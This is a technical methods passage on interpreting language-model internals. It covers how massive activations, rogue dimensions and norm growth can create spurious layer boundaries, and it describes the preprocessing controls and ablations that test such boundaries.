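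### A matched-norm simulation

The researcher can test whether growth is enough to produce a boundary by replacing the model's updates with random ones of the same size. The researcher first records the length of the stream, the length of the update and the cosine between them for every token and layer. The simulation starts from the real embedding vectors and, at each layer, adds a vector with the update's measured length for that token but a new random direction. In thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular to the stream and to one another. The researcher then runs the same tools and boundary rule on the simulated stream, and repeats the process perhaps 100 times.

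A second version also gives each random update the measured cosine with the stream, which makes the simulated stream grow exactly as the real one does. This version is useful for comparing distant layers but useless for adjacent-layer cosine, which it always reproduces. The old vector, the update and the new vector form a triangle, and the lengths of its sides determine its angles:

cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = (‖h_l‖² + ‖h_{l+1}‖² − ‖u‖²) / (2 ‖h_l‖ ‖h_{l+1}‖)

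A token's cosine similarity between adjacent layers is determined by the lengths of the residual stream before the layer, the stream after it, and the update the layer adds. If a researcher reports one boundary in the cosine curve and another in the curves of stream and update length, the two boundaries are the same finding.

| Where the boundary appears | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| In the simulation with measured lengths only | The sizes of the updates are enough to produce it |
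| Only when the simulation also matches the cosine with the stream | The updates begin to point more, or less, along the stream |
| In the real model but in neither simulation | Growth is not the cause |

For example, suppose a stream has received 16 perpendicular updates of length 1, so its length is 4, and layer 17 adds a perpendicular update of length 3. The cosine between the stream after layer 16 and after layer 17 is 0.80, while the cosines for the steps just before and after are 0.97 and 0.98. The simulation would reproduce this dip. The researcher could say that layer 17 writes an unusually large update, but would need other evidence that it does a new kind of processing.

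Gahtan and colleagues published something close to this test for sixteen models, using a formula in place of random vectors. They summarize how slowly CKA falls with distance in a single score, which is 1 if all the layers are identical and higher if they differ more. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.48. The formula predicts 1.94 for perpendicular updates of equal size and about 2.5 for perpendicular updates of the measured sizes, so update size alone predicts less similarity between layers than there is. Adding the measured correlations between updates lowers the prediction to about 1.06, which overstates the similarity. The errors had the same signs in all sixteen models. Correlated updates are therefore an important part of the similarity, but a score that averages over the whole model can't test for a boundary at one layer.

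The simulation needs many more tokens than the vectors have coordinates. With 10,000 samples and 1,024 coordinates, Gahtan and colleagues still measured a CKA of about 0.09 between unrelated random layers. Researchers should also run the simulation with and without the first token, because that token's vector suddenly lengthens, and this would otherwise carry over into the simulated stream.

Random updates contain no information about the text, so this simulation can't test a lens or a probe that detects meaning. To test the probe, the researcher can instead take one layer's vectors, rescale them to each layer's average length in turn, and retrain the probe each time with the original penalty. The vectors contain the same information each time, so any bend in the accuracy curve comes from length alone.

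## Choosing preprocessing controls

A preprocessing control changes the saved vectors before the researcher applies the tools, and leaves the model unchanged. Each control removes some artifacts and misses others, and most can also delete a real signal. The choice therefore depends on which artifact seems likely after the earlier checks.

### Dropping tokens

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one long vector creates a dominant direction. Dropping the tokens with massive activations removes that direction but doesn't correct for rogue dimensions or norm growth. It also removes any real contribution from those tokens, so it is the wrong control for a claim about attention sinks.

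Leaving out the first position may not be enough. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured the first principal component's share of the variance at a middle layer, with and without certain tokens.

| Model and input | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BOS token added | 96.6 percent | 2.9 percent | 2.9 percent |
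| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS token | 98.2 percent | 91.3 percent | 91.3 percent |
| Gemma-2-2B, BOS token added | 76.5 percent | 66.7 percent | 14.9 percent |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 percent | 99.7 percent | 99.7 percent |

In Llama, dropping the first position works only if the text begins with a BOS token. In Gemma, dropping the special tokens matters more, possibly because padding pushed the BOS token out of position zero in shorter texts. In Qwen, neither step helps. Dropping tokens from a list based on their measured norms is safer than dropping a fixed position.

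### Subtracting the mean

Centering subtracts each layer's average vector, which removes whatever all the tokens share, such as a huge coordinate with the same value everywhere. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that centering changes the angles between vectors but preserves the distances. Centering can therefore change a cosine curve but not a TwoNN estimate. The shared vector may also have a function, as it seems to in Phi-2.

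*Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) describes centering as a way to make a similarity measure invariant to translation when it isn't already. Linear CKA already has this invariance, so subtracting the mean beforehand doesn't change its score.

Subtracting the mean before computing the cosine between neighbouring layers is useful because it removes an offset common to all the tokens. Lawson and colleagues did this and gave norm growth as the reason, but cosine already ignores vector length. Centering also doesn't remove the similarity that comes from a shared running sum.

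### Standardizing each dimension

Standardizing gives every coordinate a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a rogue dimension no longer dominates, whether its mean or its variance was the problem. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured the effect with the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. The ratio is close to 1 if one direction holds nearly all the variance, and it equals the number of directions if they share the variance evenly. Standardizing, with attention-sink tokens excluded, raised the ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama-3.1-8B. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, where no coordinate held more than 1.4 percent of the variance, it rose from 43 to 94.

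Standardizing gives a nearly constant coordinate the same weight as one that varies a lot, so it can amplify noise and hide a real difference in scale. It also rescales each coordinate separately. If a dominant direction is spread evenly over all the coordinates, they have similar variances, and dividing by their standard deviations leaves the direction as dominant as before.

### Removing dimensions or components

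Deleting a named coordinate and deleting a principal component remove different things. As *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) points out, a huge, nearly constant coordinate has a large mean and a small variation around it. Centering removes the mean, and removing a principal component of the centered data removes variation. Deleting the coordinate removes both, along with any function it has, such as the adjustment for common tokens described earlier.

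Removing principal components also works on a direction spread over many coordinates, but the researcher has to decide how many to remove, and one may be enough. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* studied sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a layer's vectors from a few features at a time. In Pythia-160M, only 4 percent of the 50 most important features reappeared in a second training run. Removing one component from the vectors raised this to 86 percent, and removing 2 to 50 gave 74 to 90 percent.

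The information lost depends on the model and the property. In the same study, removing the first component changed the accuracy of linear classifiers for sentiment, emotion and news topics by at most 0.2 percentage points in any of eight models. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the share of variation in next-token surprisal (how improbable the next token is under the model) that a linear fit could predict fell from 55 to 19 percent. Much of this loss may occur because the first component in that model mostly separates the BOS token from the rest, and the first word of a text, which follows the BOS token, is hard to predict.

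Removing many components can leave vectors that are very different from the originals. *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed 30 components after each of four kinds of preprocessing, and CKA between the result and the original was between −0.08 and −0.05 (the version of CKA used can be negative). A heatmap computed after such a removal describes what remains and may reveal little about the original vectors.

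### Normalizing, whitening and ranks

Scaling every token's vector to length 1 removes differences in length between tokens and between layers. In the example of 512 perpendicular vectors, normalizing would raise the entropy from 0.50 nats to its maximum of 6.24. But normalizing doesn't change the vectors' directions, so a rogue dimension keeps its share of each vector, and a few inputs with a distinct direction can still create a block, as they did in the image networks.

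Normalizing can also amplify noise. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes this for small image patches. After centering, a nearly uniform patch contains almost nothing but noise, and scaling it to length 1 makes that noise as large as the content of any other patch.

Whitening rescales a layer's vectors so that every direction has the same variance. This removes every dominant direction, but also the differences in variance that some tools measure. After full whitening, matrix entropy is at its maximum at every layer, so it can't show a boundary. CKA also fails if there are fewer tokens than coordinates. With 512 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, whitening normally puts all the tokens at equal distances from one another, so CKA is 1 between any two layers.

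After whitening, the cosine between a token's vectors at two layers also depends on which whitening matrices the researcher chose. *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (2020) notes that whitened data stays white under any rotation, so there are infinitely many whitening matrices. Whitening may add noise too. In *Geometric Stability*, it lowered a stability score from 0.98 to 0.50 before any components were removed.

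Ranking replaces each coordinate of a vector with its position in the order from smallest to largest. The correlation between two ranked vectors is Spearman's correlation. A rogue dimension still takes the top or bottom rank, but its size no longer matters. With 768 coordinates, a dimension that ranks first in both vectors adds only about 0.004 to the correlation. However, ranking can give a tiny difference between two coordinates as much weight as a large one.

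Distances can also be ranked, by comparing which inputs are nearest neighbours at each layer. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B with those of FLAN-T5, an encoder-decoder model. CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 for untrained copies, which would suggest that training made the models less alike. The nearest-neighbour measure gave 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. The paper attributes CKA's higher score for the untrained models to outlier dimensions. This explanation is consistent with the method, which had already excluded Qwen's first token.

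### Analysing updates instead of states

The researcher can also subtract each layer's input from its output and apply the tools to these updates. Two layers' updates have no terms in common, so they don't look alike merely because of a shared running sum. A massive activation also affects fewer layers; in Llama 2 7B, it would dominate the updates of layers 2 and 31 but not those in between.

Updates have their own artifacts. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) reports that they are highly anisotropic, so a few directions may still dominate a similarity score. Their size also varies across layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* found that the first few and last layers contribute much more than the others.

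*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the norm of the updates relative to the norm of the residual stream drops sharply near the middle of the network. Gradual norm growth wouldn't produce a sharp drop, so this is better evidence for a boundary than a slowly rising cosine similarity. But the ratio could fall because the updates shrink or because the stream's norm suddenly grows, so the two norms need separate plots.

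An update can also change the stream's length and direction by different amounts. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) separates these effects by splitting an update u into a part along the stream vector h and a part perpendicular to it:

new vector = (1 + α) h + u⊥, where α = (u · h) / ‖h‖²

Suppose the residual stream vector has length 100, and the update has a part of length 3 parallel to it and a part of length 4 perpendicular to it. The update lengthens the vector by about 3 percent and turns it by about 2 degrees. Plotting the two parts separately shows whether a boundary comes from growth or from turning.

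A layer's update omits what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, although later layers can still use it. If layer 3 writes a word's meaning into the stream, a probe trained on layer 19's update may not detect it. A drop in that probe's accuracy would not mean the model had lost the information.

### Which control removes which artifact

In this table, "removes" means that the artifact no longer dominates the measurement.

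| Control | One huge token | Huge constant dimension | Huge varying dimension | Longer vectors at later layers | Similarity from the shared running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the token | Removes | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Subtract the layer mean | Leaves | Removes | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Standardize each dimension | Reduces | Removes | Removes | Removes | Leaves |
| Remove named dimensions | Removes, if they hold the spikes | Removes | Removes | Leaves | Leaves |
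| Center, then remove top components | Mostly removes | Removes | Removes | Leaves | Leaves |
| Normalize each token | Removes its extra length | Leaves | Leaves | Removes | Leaves |
| Whiten | Reduces | Removes | Removes | Removes | Leaves |
| Rank the coordinates | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Removes | Leaves |
| Analyse updates | Limits to layers that add or cancel it | Limits to layers that write it | Limits to layers that write it | Reduces | Removes |

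### Why the order matters

Centering hardly changes a single token vector that is much longer than the rest. In the example with one vector of length 100 and 511 of length 1, centering subtracts only 1/512 of the long vector from itself, along with a small contribution from the others. The long vector still has a length of about 99.8, and the top direction still accounts for 95 percent of the variance.

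Standardizing all the tokens together causes a different problem. Suppose one token out of n has a spike in some coordinate, and the others have values near zero there. After standardization, the values in that coordinate are

spike: √(n − 1)

every other token: about −1 / √(n − 1)

The size of the spike cancels out, so with 512 tokens the spike is 22.6 standard deviations above the mean whether it was originally 100 or 10,000, and the other tokens are at about −0.04.

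The larger loss is among the ordinary tokens. If their values in that coordinate have a standard deviation of 1 and the spike is 1,000, including the spike raises the standard deviation to about 44. Dividing by 44 leaves the ordinary tokens with almost no variation there. This loss occurs only while the massive activation is present, so the control can create a small boundary of its own at the layers where the activation appears and disappears.

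By contrast, the huge token's whole vector may end up with a fairly normal length. With spikes in three of its 4,096 coordinates, it would be only about 17 percent longer than a typical standardized vector. A researcher who checked only vector lengths might therefore conclude that the control had worked.

The remedy is to drop the huge token first, then center and standardize the rest. The researcher should also compute principal components after dropping tokens. Otherwise the first component points toward a token that is no longer in the data, and removing that component takes out a direction that may matter for the remaining tokens.

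A rogue dimension should be removed before normalization. Otherwise, the outlier causes normalization to shrink the other coordinates, as happens under the logit lens, and removing the outlier afterwards doesn't restore them.

### Two cases where a control changed the result

Protein language models read chains of amino acids instead of words. In *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models*, Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen (2025) measured how many dimensions the differences between proteins occupy at each layer. Their original analysis included the beginning-of-sequence token for the ESM2 models and the end-of-sequence token for Ankh. They explain in an erratum that these tokens' vectors are outliers with much larger norms and no biological meaning.

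Without the boundary tokens, Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen still found the expansion-contraction pattern, with the dimension rising in the early layers and falling later, but its absolute values were higher. Their analysis of nearest-neighbour graphs hardly changed. Such graphs, like TwoNN, hardly respond to a single distant token. They kept the old figures in the appendix for comparison.

Unusually short vectors can also mislead. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) examines the table that holds a starting vector for every vocabulary item. Using an estimator based on each item's five nearest neighbours, Quemy reproduced an earlier finding that the table's intrinsic dimension rises with model size, from 27 in Pythia-160M to 122 in Pythia-12B. After Quemy removed the shortest 10 percent of the vectors, the estimates ranged only from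 about 10 to 17.

Suppose most vectors have length ρ and are nearly perpendicular, so that any two are about 1.41ρ apart. A vector near the origin is about ρ from each of them. A few short vectors can therefore be the nearest neighbours of almost every item, all at nearly the same distance. TwoNN and similar estimators give high dimension estimates when neighbour distances are nearly equal.

Quemy also made the comparisons needed to rule out an effect of sample size. The estimate fell by at least 40 percent in eight of the eleven tables tested. In those eight, removing a random 10 percent of the vectors raised it by 6 to 10 percent. For Pythia-160M, where the estimate had fallen from 27 to 10, returning a random quarter of the removed vectors raised it to 26.

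Normalizing every vector gave similarly low estimates for most of the tables. GLM-4.7 was an exception. Its estimate rose from 71 to 90 because it has 485 near-zero vectors that all point the same way, and normalizing moves them to a single point. When Quemy removed the shortest vectors and normalized the rest, the estimate was 17.

These results are for the embedding table, before any layer has run, so they don't establish whether short vectors distort dimension curves over depth. A researcher can test this by repeating the estimates without the 10 percent of tokens with the shortest vectors, leaving out the same tokens at every layer.

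### When corrections disagree

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested other corrections against the human ratings of word similarity, but standardizing was the most successful overall. Removing seven principal components generally helped, but the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched the ratings poorly. In RoBERTa, removing one component worked better than removing seven. In GPT-2's final layer, removing any number of components made no significant difference. Ranking helped at every layer of every model, though often less than standardizing or removing components.

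A correction that works better at some layers than others can change the shape of a curve. GPT-2 would appear to lose word meaning in its last layer after component removal, but not after standardization. Timkey and van Schijndel had reason to prefer standardization based on human ratings, which didn't depend on where any boundary fell.

Reblitz-Richardson found that two corrections led to opposite conclusions. The test measured how much of the refusal direction lies within a set of moral directions, compared with control directions. Standardization gave scores of 0.20 for refusal and 0.10 for the controls, while removing the dominant directions gave 0.21 for refusal and 0.45 to 0.55 for the controls. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that such vectors are too degenerate for either correction and recommends measuring at a different token position or using a different prompt format.

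### How a control can mislead

A control can create an apparent boundary if its effect differs between layers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* filtered Qwen3-8B's tokens by comparing each token's norm with the layer's median. The table gives the first principal component's share of the variance.

| Layer | All tokens | Without tokens above 10 times the median | Without tokens above 20 times the median |
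|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.7 percent | 2.9 percent | 2.9 percent |
| 18 | 99.1 percent | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 30 | 75.0 percent | 8.0 percent | 74.9 percent |

Each cutoff removes about 0.8 percent of the tokens at layers 7 and 18. At layer 30, the higher cutoff removes almost none, so the share jumps from 2.5 to 75 percent between layers 18 and 30. This jump doesn't appear with the lower cutoff. Dropping the same tokens at every layer would avoid the problem.

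The same applies to other controls. The researcher has to recalculate means, standard deviations and principal components at each layer, but should keep the list of deleted coordinates and the number of removed components fixed across layers. A rule that removes enough components to eliminate 90 percent of the variance might remove one at layer 10 and fifty at layer 2.

Researchers can also go wrong by choosing a control after seeing its result. Suppose an artificial boundary has a 20 percent chance of surviving each of nine controls, independently. It then has an 87 percent chance of surviving at least one. Real controls overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but readers can't estimate it if a researcher reports only the control that the boundary survived.

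Preprocessing that removes a direction also needs a matched control that removes a random one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained a shared set of features on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. About 3 percent of the 50 most important features recurred across training runs. Removing the first principal component from each layer raised this to 93 percent, while removing a random direction left it at about 3 percent. Without the random control, we couldn't tell whether removing any direction would have produced the same improvement.

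### A protocol to fix in advance

The researcher should write the plan after checking for artifacts but before recomputing the boundary.

1. Name the boundary, the tools, the rule for locating it and the tolerance for agreement.
2. Run the model on the complete text, then drop the saved vectors of the listed tokens, using the same list at every layer.
3. Subtract the mean from the remaining vectors. Then either standardize them or remove a fixed set of coordinates or a fixed number of components. Normalize or rank last, if at all.
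4. Repeat each removal with random tokens, coordinates or directions, perhaps 100 times, and with the next-ranked ones.
5. State which results would count against the boundary, and what to conclude if two controls disagree.
6. Report the boundary from the raw vectors and after every planned control, including those that removed it. If the plan has to change, publish the change with its date and reason, as Reblitz-Richardson did.

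## Intervening on the artifact inside the model

Dropping the BOS token from the saved vectors shows how much of a boundary comes from that token's own vector. It can't show how the token affected the other vectors, because they already contain whatever they received from it. An intervention changes the computation itself, so if the researcher removes a massive activation while the model is running, every later layer computes its output without it.

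The most useful comparison leaves out the BOS token both times:

effect on the other tokens = measurement after the intervention − measurement in the intact model

Suppose the matrix entropy in a model's middle layers is 2 percent of its maximum when the BOS token is included in the measurement and 48 percent when it is excluded. If the other tokens' entropy stays at 48 percent when the model runs without massive activations, the massive activations lowered the measured entropy but didn't compress those tokens. If it rises to 70 percent, the massive activations were also compressing those tokens.

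### Removing the feed-forward output at the BOS token

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed massive activations at the layers where they arise. In those layers they left out the feed-forward block's output at the BOS token, so that

new BOS vector = old BOS vector + attention output

The block ran normally at every other token.

In LLaMA3 8B, it was enough to do this in the first layer. Entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate, normally 0.85 to 1.0, was zero throughout the model. The BOS vector was never more than about twice as long as the others. (The paper gives entropy in bits but labels similar plots as normalized entropy, so 0.5 probably means half the maximum. A literal 0.5 bits would still be strong compression.)

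The fall in the sink rate is good evidence that massive activations cause the sinks in this model. By the theorem, one long vector forces entropy down, but other causes are possible. Entropy stayed fairly high after the removal, so nothing else in the ablated model was compressing the vectors as strongly. The other tokens may still have been compressed in the intact model, where the sinks were also affecting them.

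Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to ablate more than one layer in some models. They removed the output of the fourth and fifth layers in Qwen2 7B, and of the first, sixth, seventh and eighth layers in Pythia 410M. Where massive activations develop in several steps, removing one step only partly restored the entropy. A boundary that remains after a single layer is ablated may therefore still come from massive activations.

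Another experiment clipped the largest value in Pythia 410M's BOS vector to a range from −γ to γ. Entropy rose as γ fell, and sinks generally weakened, though less predictably. One figure caption gives the opposite direction for compression, contradicting both the text and the theorem. Clipping can shrink the massive activation gradually. If a boundary fades steadily as γ falls, that is more convincing evidence that it depends on the activation than if it disappears after a single drastic change.

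In some models the sinks persisted even though the entropy recovered, so massive activations can't be the only cause of sinks there. Removing the BOS token's output may also miss large values at other tokens. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* reports massive activations at every token in the Pythia models. Values that are large at every token behave more like rogue dimensions, and ablating one position would leave most of them in place.

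Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report only entropy, sink rate and BOS norm for the ablated models. They don't report perplexity, so it isn't clear whether these models could still predict text. They also don't report lens or probe results, or any separate measurement of tokens other than BOS.

### What removal does to the model's predictions

Removing massive activations can severely impair a model. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* set them to zero once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the model continue. In Llama 2 7B, this changed at most four activations per text, but average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm.

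Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts did no harm either, which suggests that they act as constants and carry little information about the text. But this replacement can't test a stage boundary, because the massive activations remain and would still lower the entropy. The replacement changes nothing at a shared BOS token, because the vector there is the same for every prompt. If massive activations also occur at later tokens, starting and later tokens should have separate averages, as in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), which treats starting and non-starting tokens as two groups.

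The damage also depends on where in the feed-forward block the massive values are removed. The block's last step is a projection that turns its internal values into an update to the stream. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) set the massive values to zero either just before or just after this projection. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing them before the projection did little damage, while removing them after it was catastrophic. In GPT-2, neither did serious damage.

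| Intervention | Model | WikiText perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set massive activations in the stream to zero | Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | Infinite |
| Set massive activations in the stream to zero | Llama 2 13B | 4.88 | 5,729 |
| Replace them with their averages | Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Zero the massive values after the last projection | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.94 | 21,601 |
| Zero the massive values before the last projection | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.94 | 7.15 |
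| Zero the massive values after the last projection | GPT-2 | 14.80 | 14.91 |

The contrast in Llama 3.1 8B is puzzling, because either change should keep the massive activations out of the stream. Raman and colleagues don't explain it. One difference is that zeroing a value before the projection removes everything it would have written, while zeroing the largest outputs leaves its smaller effects on other coordinates. The ablation by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removes the whole output, so it may resemble the milder version. Without a perplexity figure, we can't tell whether the damage to their LLaMA3 8B was slight, catastrophic or somewhere in between.

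The researcher should also check that the massive activations haven't moved to another token. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B they occur at the first full stop if the text has no BOS token. Adding a BOS token moves them from the full stop to the BOS token. Removing them from the BOS token might let them form at the full stop again, and a plot of the BOS vector alone would not show this.

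### Separating massive activations from what they do

In a decoder-only model, the BOS token can affect later tokens only through its keys and values. Its key helps determine how much attention it receives, and its value is what the other tokens receive from it. In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this to remove massive activations while preserving their function. They set the affected token's activations to zero before the last projection, then inserted precomputed keys and values for that token in later layers.

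The models worked almost as well as before. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.48 in Llama 2 7B, from 3.32 to 3.33 in Llama 2 70B and from 5.32 to 5.35 in a Mistral model. These models apparently need the constant keys and values, but they don't need huge numbers in the stream to produce them.

For a stage claim, however, this intervention provides almost no evidence beyond what dropping the token from the saved vectors provides. If the inserted keys and values exactly matched the originals, every other token would have the same vectors as in the intact model, so no tool applied to those tokens could detect a difference. An intervention has to change the keys or values to test whether massive activations create phases in the other tokens.

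Shi and colleagues did nearly the reverse in Qwen3-4B. They left the massive activation in the stream but masked part of the first token's input to attention in the later layers, starting with the coordinates that have the largest normalization gains. This weakened the sinks. Masking 10 to 70 percent of the coordinates slightly raised the average score on five benchmarks, from 64.4 to between 64.6 and 64.9. Masking all the coordinates lowered the average to 37.9, though a model fine-tuned with the full mask scored 62.2.

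The choice of coordinates mattered because masking random ones or those with the largest activations substantially lowered performance. With the better choice, partial masking can weaken sinks in a model that still works. A researcher could re-measure the other tokens at each masking level to see whether the boundary weakens along with the sinks.

### Models trained without massive activations

Researchers can train a model that never develops massive activations instead of removing them from a finished one. Its layers learn to work without them, so sudden damage from their removal doesn't confound the results. Sun and colleagues trained variants of a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, mostly on 100 billion tokens each. Some variants suppressed massive activations, some suppressed sinks, and some did both.

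| Variant | Perplexity | Share of heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm model | 10.1 | 46.0 percent | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7 percent | 520 |
| Same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 percent | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0 percent | 153 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0 percent | 38,470 |
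| A learned gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4 percent | 186 |

DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so one huge coordinate can't shrink the others. The gate scales each head's output according to the current vector.

The first three variants still have sinks, but their massive activations are much smaller. The model trained only on long contexts has far fewer sinks, although its largest activation is ten times the standard model's. Perplexity is about the same or slightly better in all five variants. Massive activations are therefore not necessary for sinks or for good language modelling, even though removing them from a trained model can be disastrous. A trained model may depend on something that another model of the same size can work without.

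The largest activation only roughly indicates what the stage tools would show, since a value of 520 could still dominate matrix entropy if the other vectors were short. Sun and colleagues don't report entropy, lens or probe curves for these models, and running the stage tools on them would be a clean test. If the other tokens go through the same phases in the standard model and in the variants without massive activations, massive activations can't be necessary for the phases.

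The gated model is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues think sinks act as an improvised gate, letting a head contribute little when its output would not be useful. A real gate could do the same, so phases that survived in the gated model might still depend on limiting what heads contribute.

Other training results fit this explanation. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each attention head developed no massive activations and performed as well as the standard version. The GPT OSS models have a learned sink score in each head but no matching learned value, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations in them. They suggest these models still need the BOS token to supply a constant value.

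The design of the feed-forward block affects how suddenly massive activations appear. Sun and colleagues found them even in models with purely linear feed-forward blocks or with attention blocks only, but in those models the activations built up over several layers and reached only about 640 to 690. A boundary that massive activations create should be more gradual in such models. If it stayed equally sharp, it would need another explanation.

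*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested whether outliers would disappear if a model had a separate place to store its answer. The model has a scratch stream, which layers can write to and erase from, and a commitment stream, which they can only add to. By the end of training, the final prediction comes from the commitment stream alone. Outliers still formed in the commitment stream in models with 160 million and 290 million parameters.

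In the larger model, the commitment stream's largest coordinate was 7.0 times the median, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. However, it was 3.4 times its average size at the first token, compared with 1.01 times in the standard model. A penalty six times stronger on writing to the commitment stream raised this ratio from 3.4 to 4.7. Vemula concludes that the outliers are functional, because the model rebuilds them wherever it reads its answer.

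The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. The outlier was on the same coordinate in both streams, and layers copy the scratch stream into the commitment stream through a map that starts out as the identity. The outlier could therefore have been copied into the commitment stream without doing anything useful there. The standard model's figure of 1.01 also means that its outlier was about as large at other tokens as at the first, so it resembles a rogue dimension more than a massive activation. Vemula trained each configuration only once and found no difference in performance that the outliers could explain.

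### Mechanism or confounder

The Mix-Compress-Refine proposal attributes the phases to massive activations, which create the attention sinks that limit information exchange between the other tokens. But the phases may mostly describe the BOS token, since full-sequence entropy and the sink rate both depend directly on it. The other tokens might change smoothly through the same layers.

If massive activations are the mechanism, the entropy or intrinsic dimension of tokens other than BOS should change near the layer where massive activations begin, and the change should weaken or disappear when the researcher removes those activations. If they are only a confounder, both measures should vary smoothly across that layer once the researcher leaves out the BOS token.

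The mechanism account predicts that removing the artifact will flatten or shift the mid-depth peak in probe accuracy, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute this peak partly to compression. The critic would expect the peak to remain as long as the model still works.

The prediction for lenses is less definite. The rise in logit-lens accuracy near mid-depth doesn't coincide with the start or end of the massive activations, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found much the same rise with tuned lenses. A defender of the mechanism account would have to state in advance how removing the massive activations should change this rise. For example, the rise might come later because tokens keep exchanging information for longer. The critic predicts a rise at the same depth.

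The ablation in LLaMA3 8B is good evidence for the first step of the mechanism account, in which massive activations produce sinks. Sinks also change what the other tokens receive, so the critic can't say those tokens are unaffected. But none of these studies tested whether the other tokens' representations lose a boundary when the massive activations are removed. Sinks are a better candidate for the mechanism than massive activations, because the pretraining variants show that a model can have the usual number of sinks with only small activations.

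Comparing prompts that naturally produce strong and weak sinks could test whether sinks create the middle phase, without damaging the model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared such prompts in Pythia 410M and found that sink strength differed mainly in the middle and late layers, while information mixing in the early layers hardly differed. The massive activation stays nearly the same from prompt to prompt. If sinks create the middle phase, tokens other than the sink should show a clearer boundary on prompts with strong sinks. The two sets of prompts would need to be similar in length and subject, which could also affect the curves.

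### Interpreting the result

The table applies to measurements that leave out every token with massive activations. "Matched damage" is a different change to the model that makes its predictions equally bad.

| Boundary in the intact model | After removing the massive activations | After matched damage | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Absent | The original boundary came from the tokens with massive activations |
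| Present | Stays at the same layer | Stays | The boundary doesn't depend on massive activations |
| Present | Disappears or moves | Stays | Massive activations, or the sinks they cause, help create the boundary |
| Present | Disappears or moves | Disappears or moves | General damage could explain the change |
| Absent | Appears | Absent | The removal created a boundary that the intact model doesn't have |

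The third result would support the mechanism account, but it wouldn't show whether massive activations or sinks cause the boundary. The researcher could test this with partial masking, which weakens sinks while leaving massive activations in the stream. If the boundary weakens too, the sinks are the more likely cause.

Before using the table, the researcher should also remove the same layer's feed-forward output at an ordinary token, such as the one in the tenth position. If this also changes entropy and sinks, the effect isn't specific to massive activations. This control should leave the original boundary in place when measured over the full sequence.

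Ablating an ordinary token usually does too little damage to serve as a matched control, because most small removals barely affect a model's performance. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, zeroing the six largest activations in Pythia 160M lowered accuracy from 41.2 to 21.1 percent, while zeroing six random ones lowered it only to 40.6 percent. To match the damage, the researcher could add noise to the keys and values of ordinary tokens, starting at the same layer, and increase it until the loss equals that of the ablated model. Noise can itself blur a boundary, so it is worth trying more than one kind of damage. If perplexity rises drastically after the ablation, partial masking or mild clipping will be more informative than comparing two severely damaged models.

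The researcher should repeat every measurement that supported the original claim on the changed model, using the same prompts and the same rule for locating the boundary. Probes and tuned lenses should be retrained, because the old ones were trained on the original model's vectors. The researcher should compare lens predictions with the correct next token as well as with the model's final output. A damaged model may converge smoothly on a wrong answer, and measuring only the distance from the final output would show the same convergence as in a working model.

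## Finding evidence that does not share the cause

When an artifact could still explain why several tools agree, another tool adds support only if it would have given a different result had the artifact been the only cause. Good candidates are methods that change the model and observe its predictions, or examine its weights, instead of measuring the residual stream. But the same artifact can also affect some of these methods through a different mechanism.

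### Deleting and swapping layers

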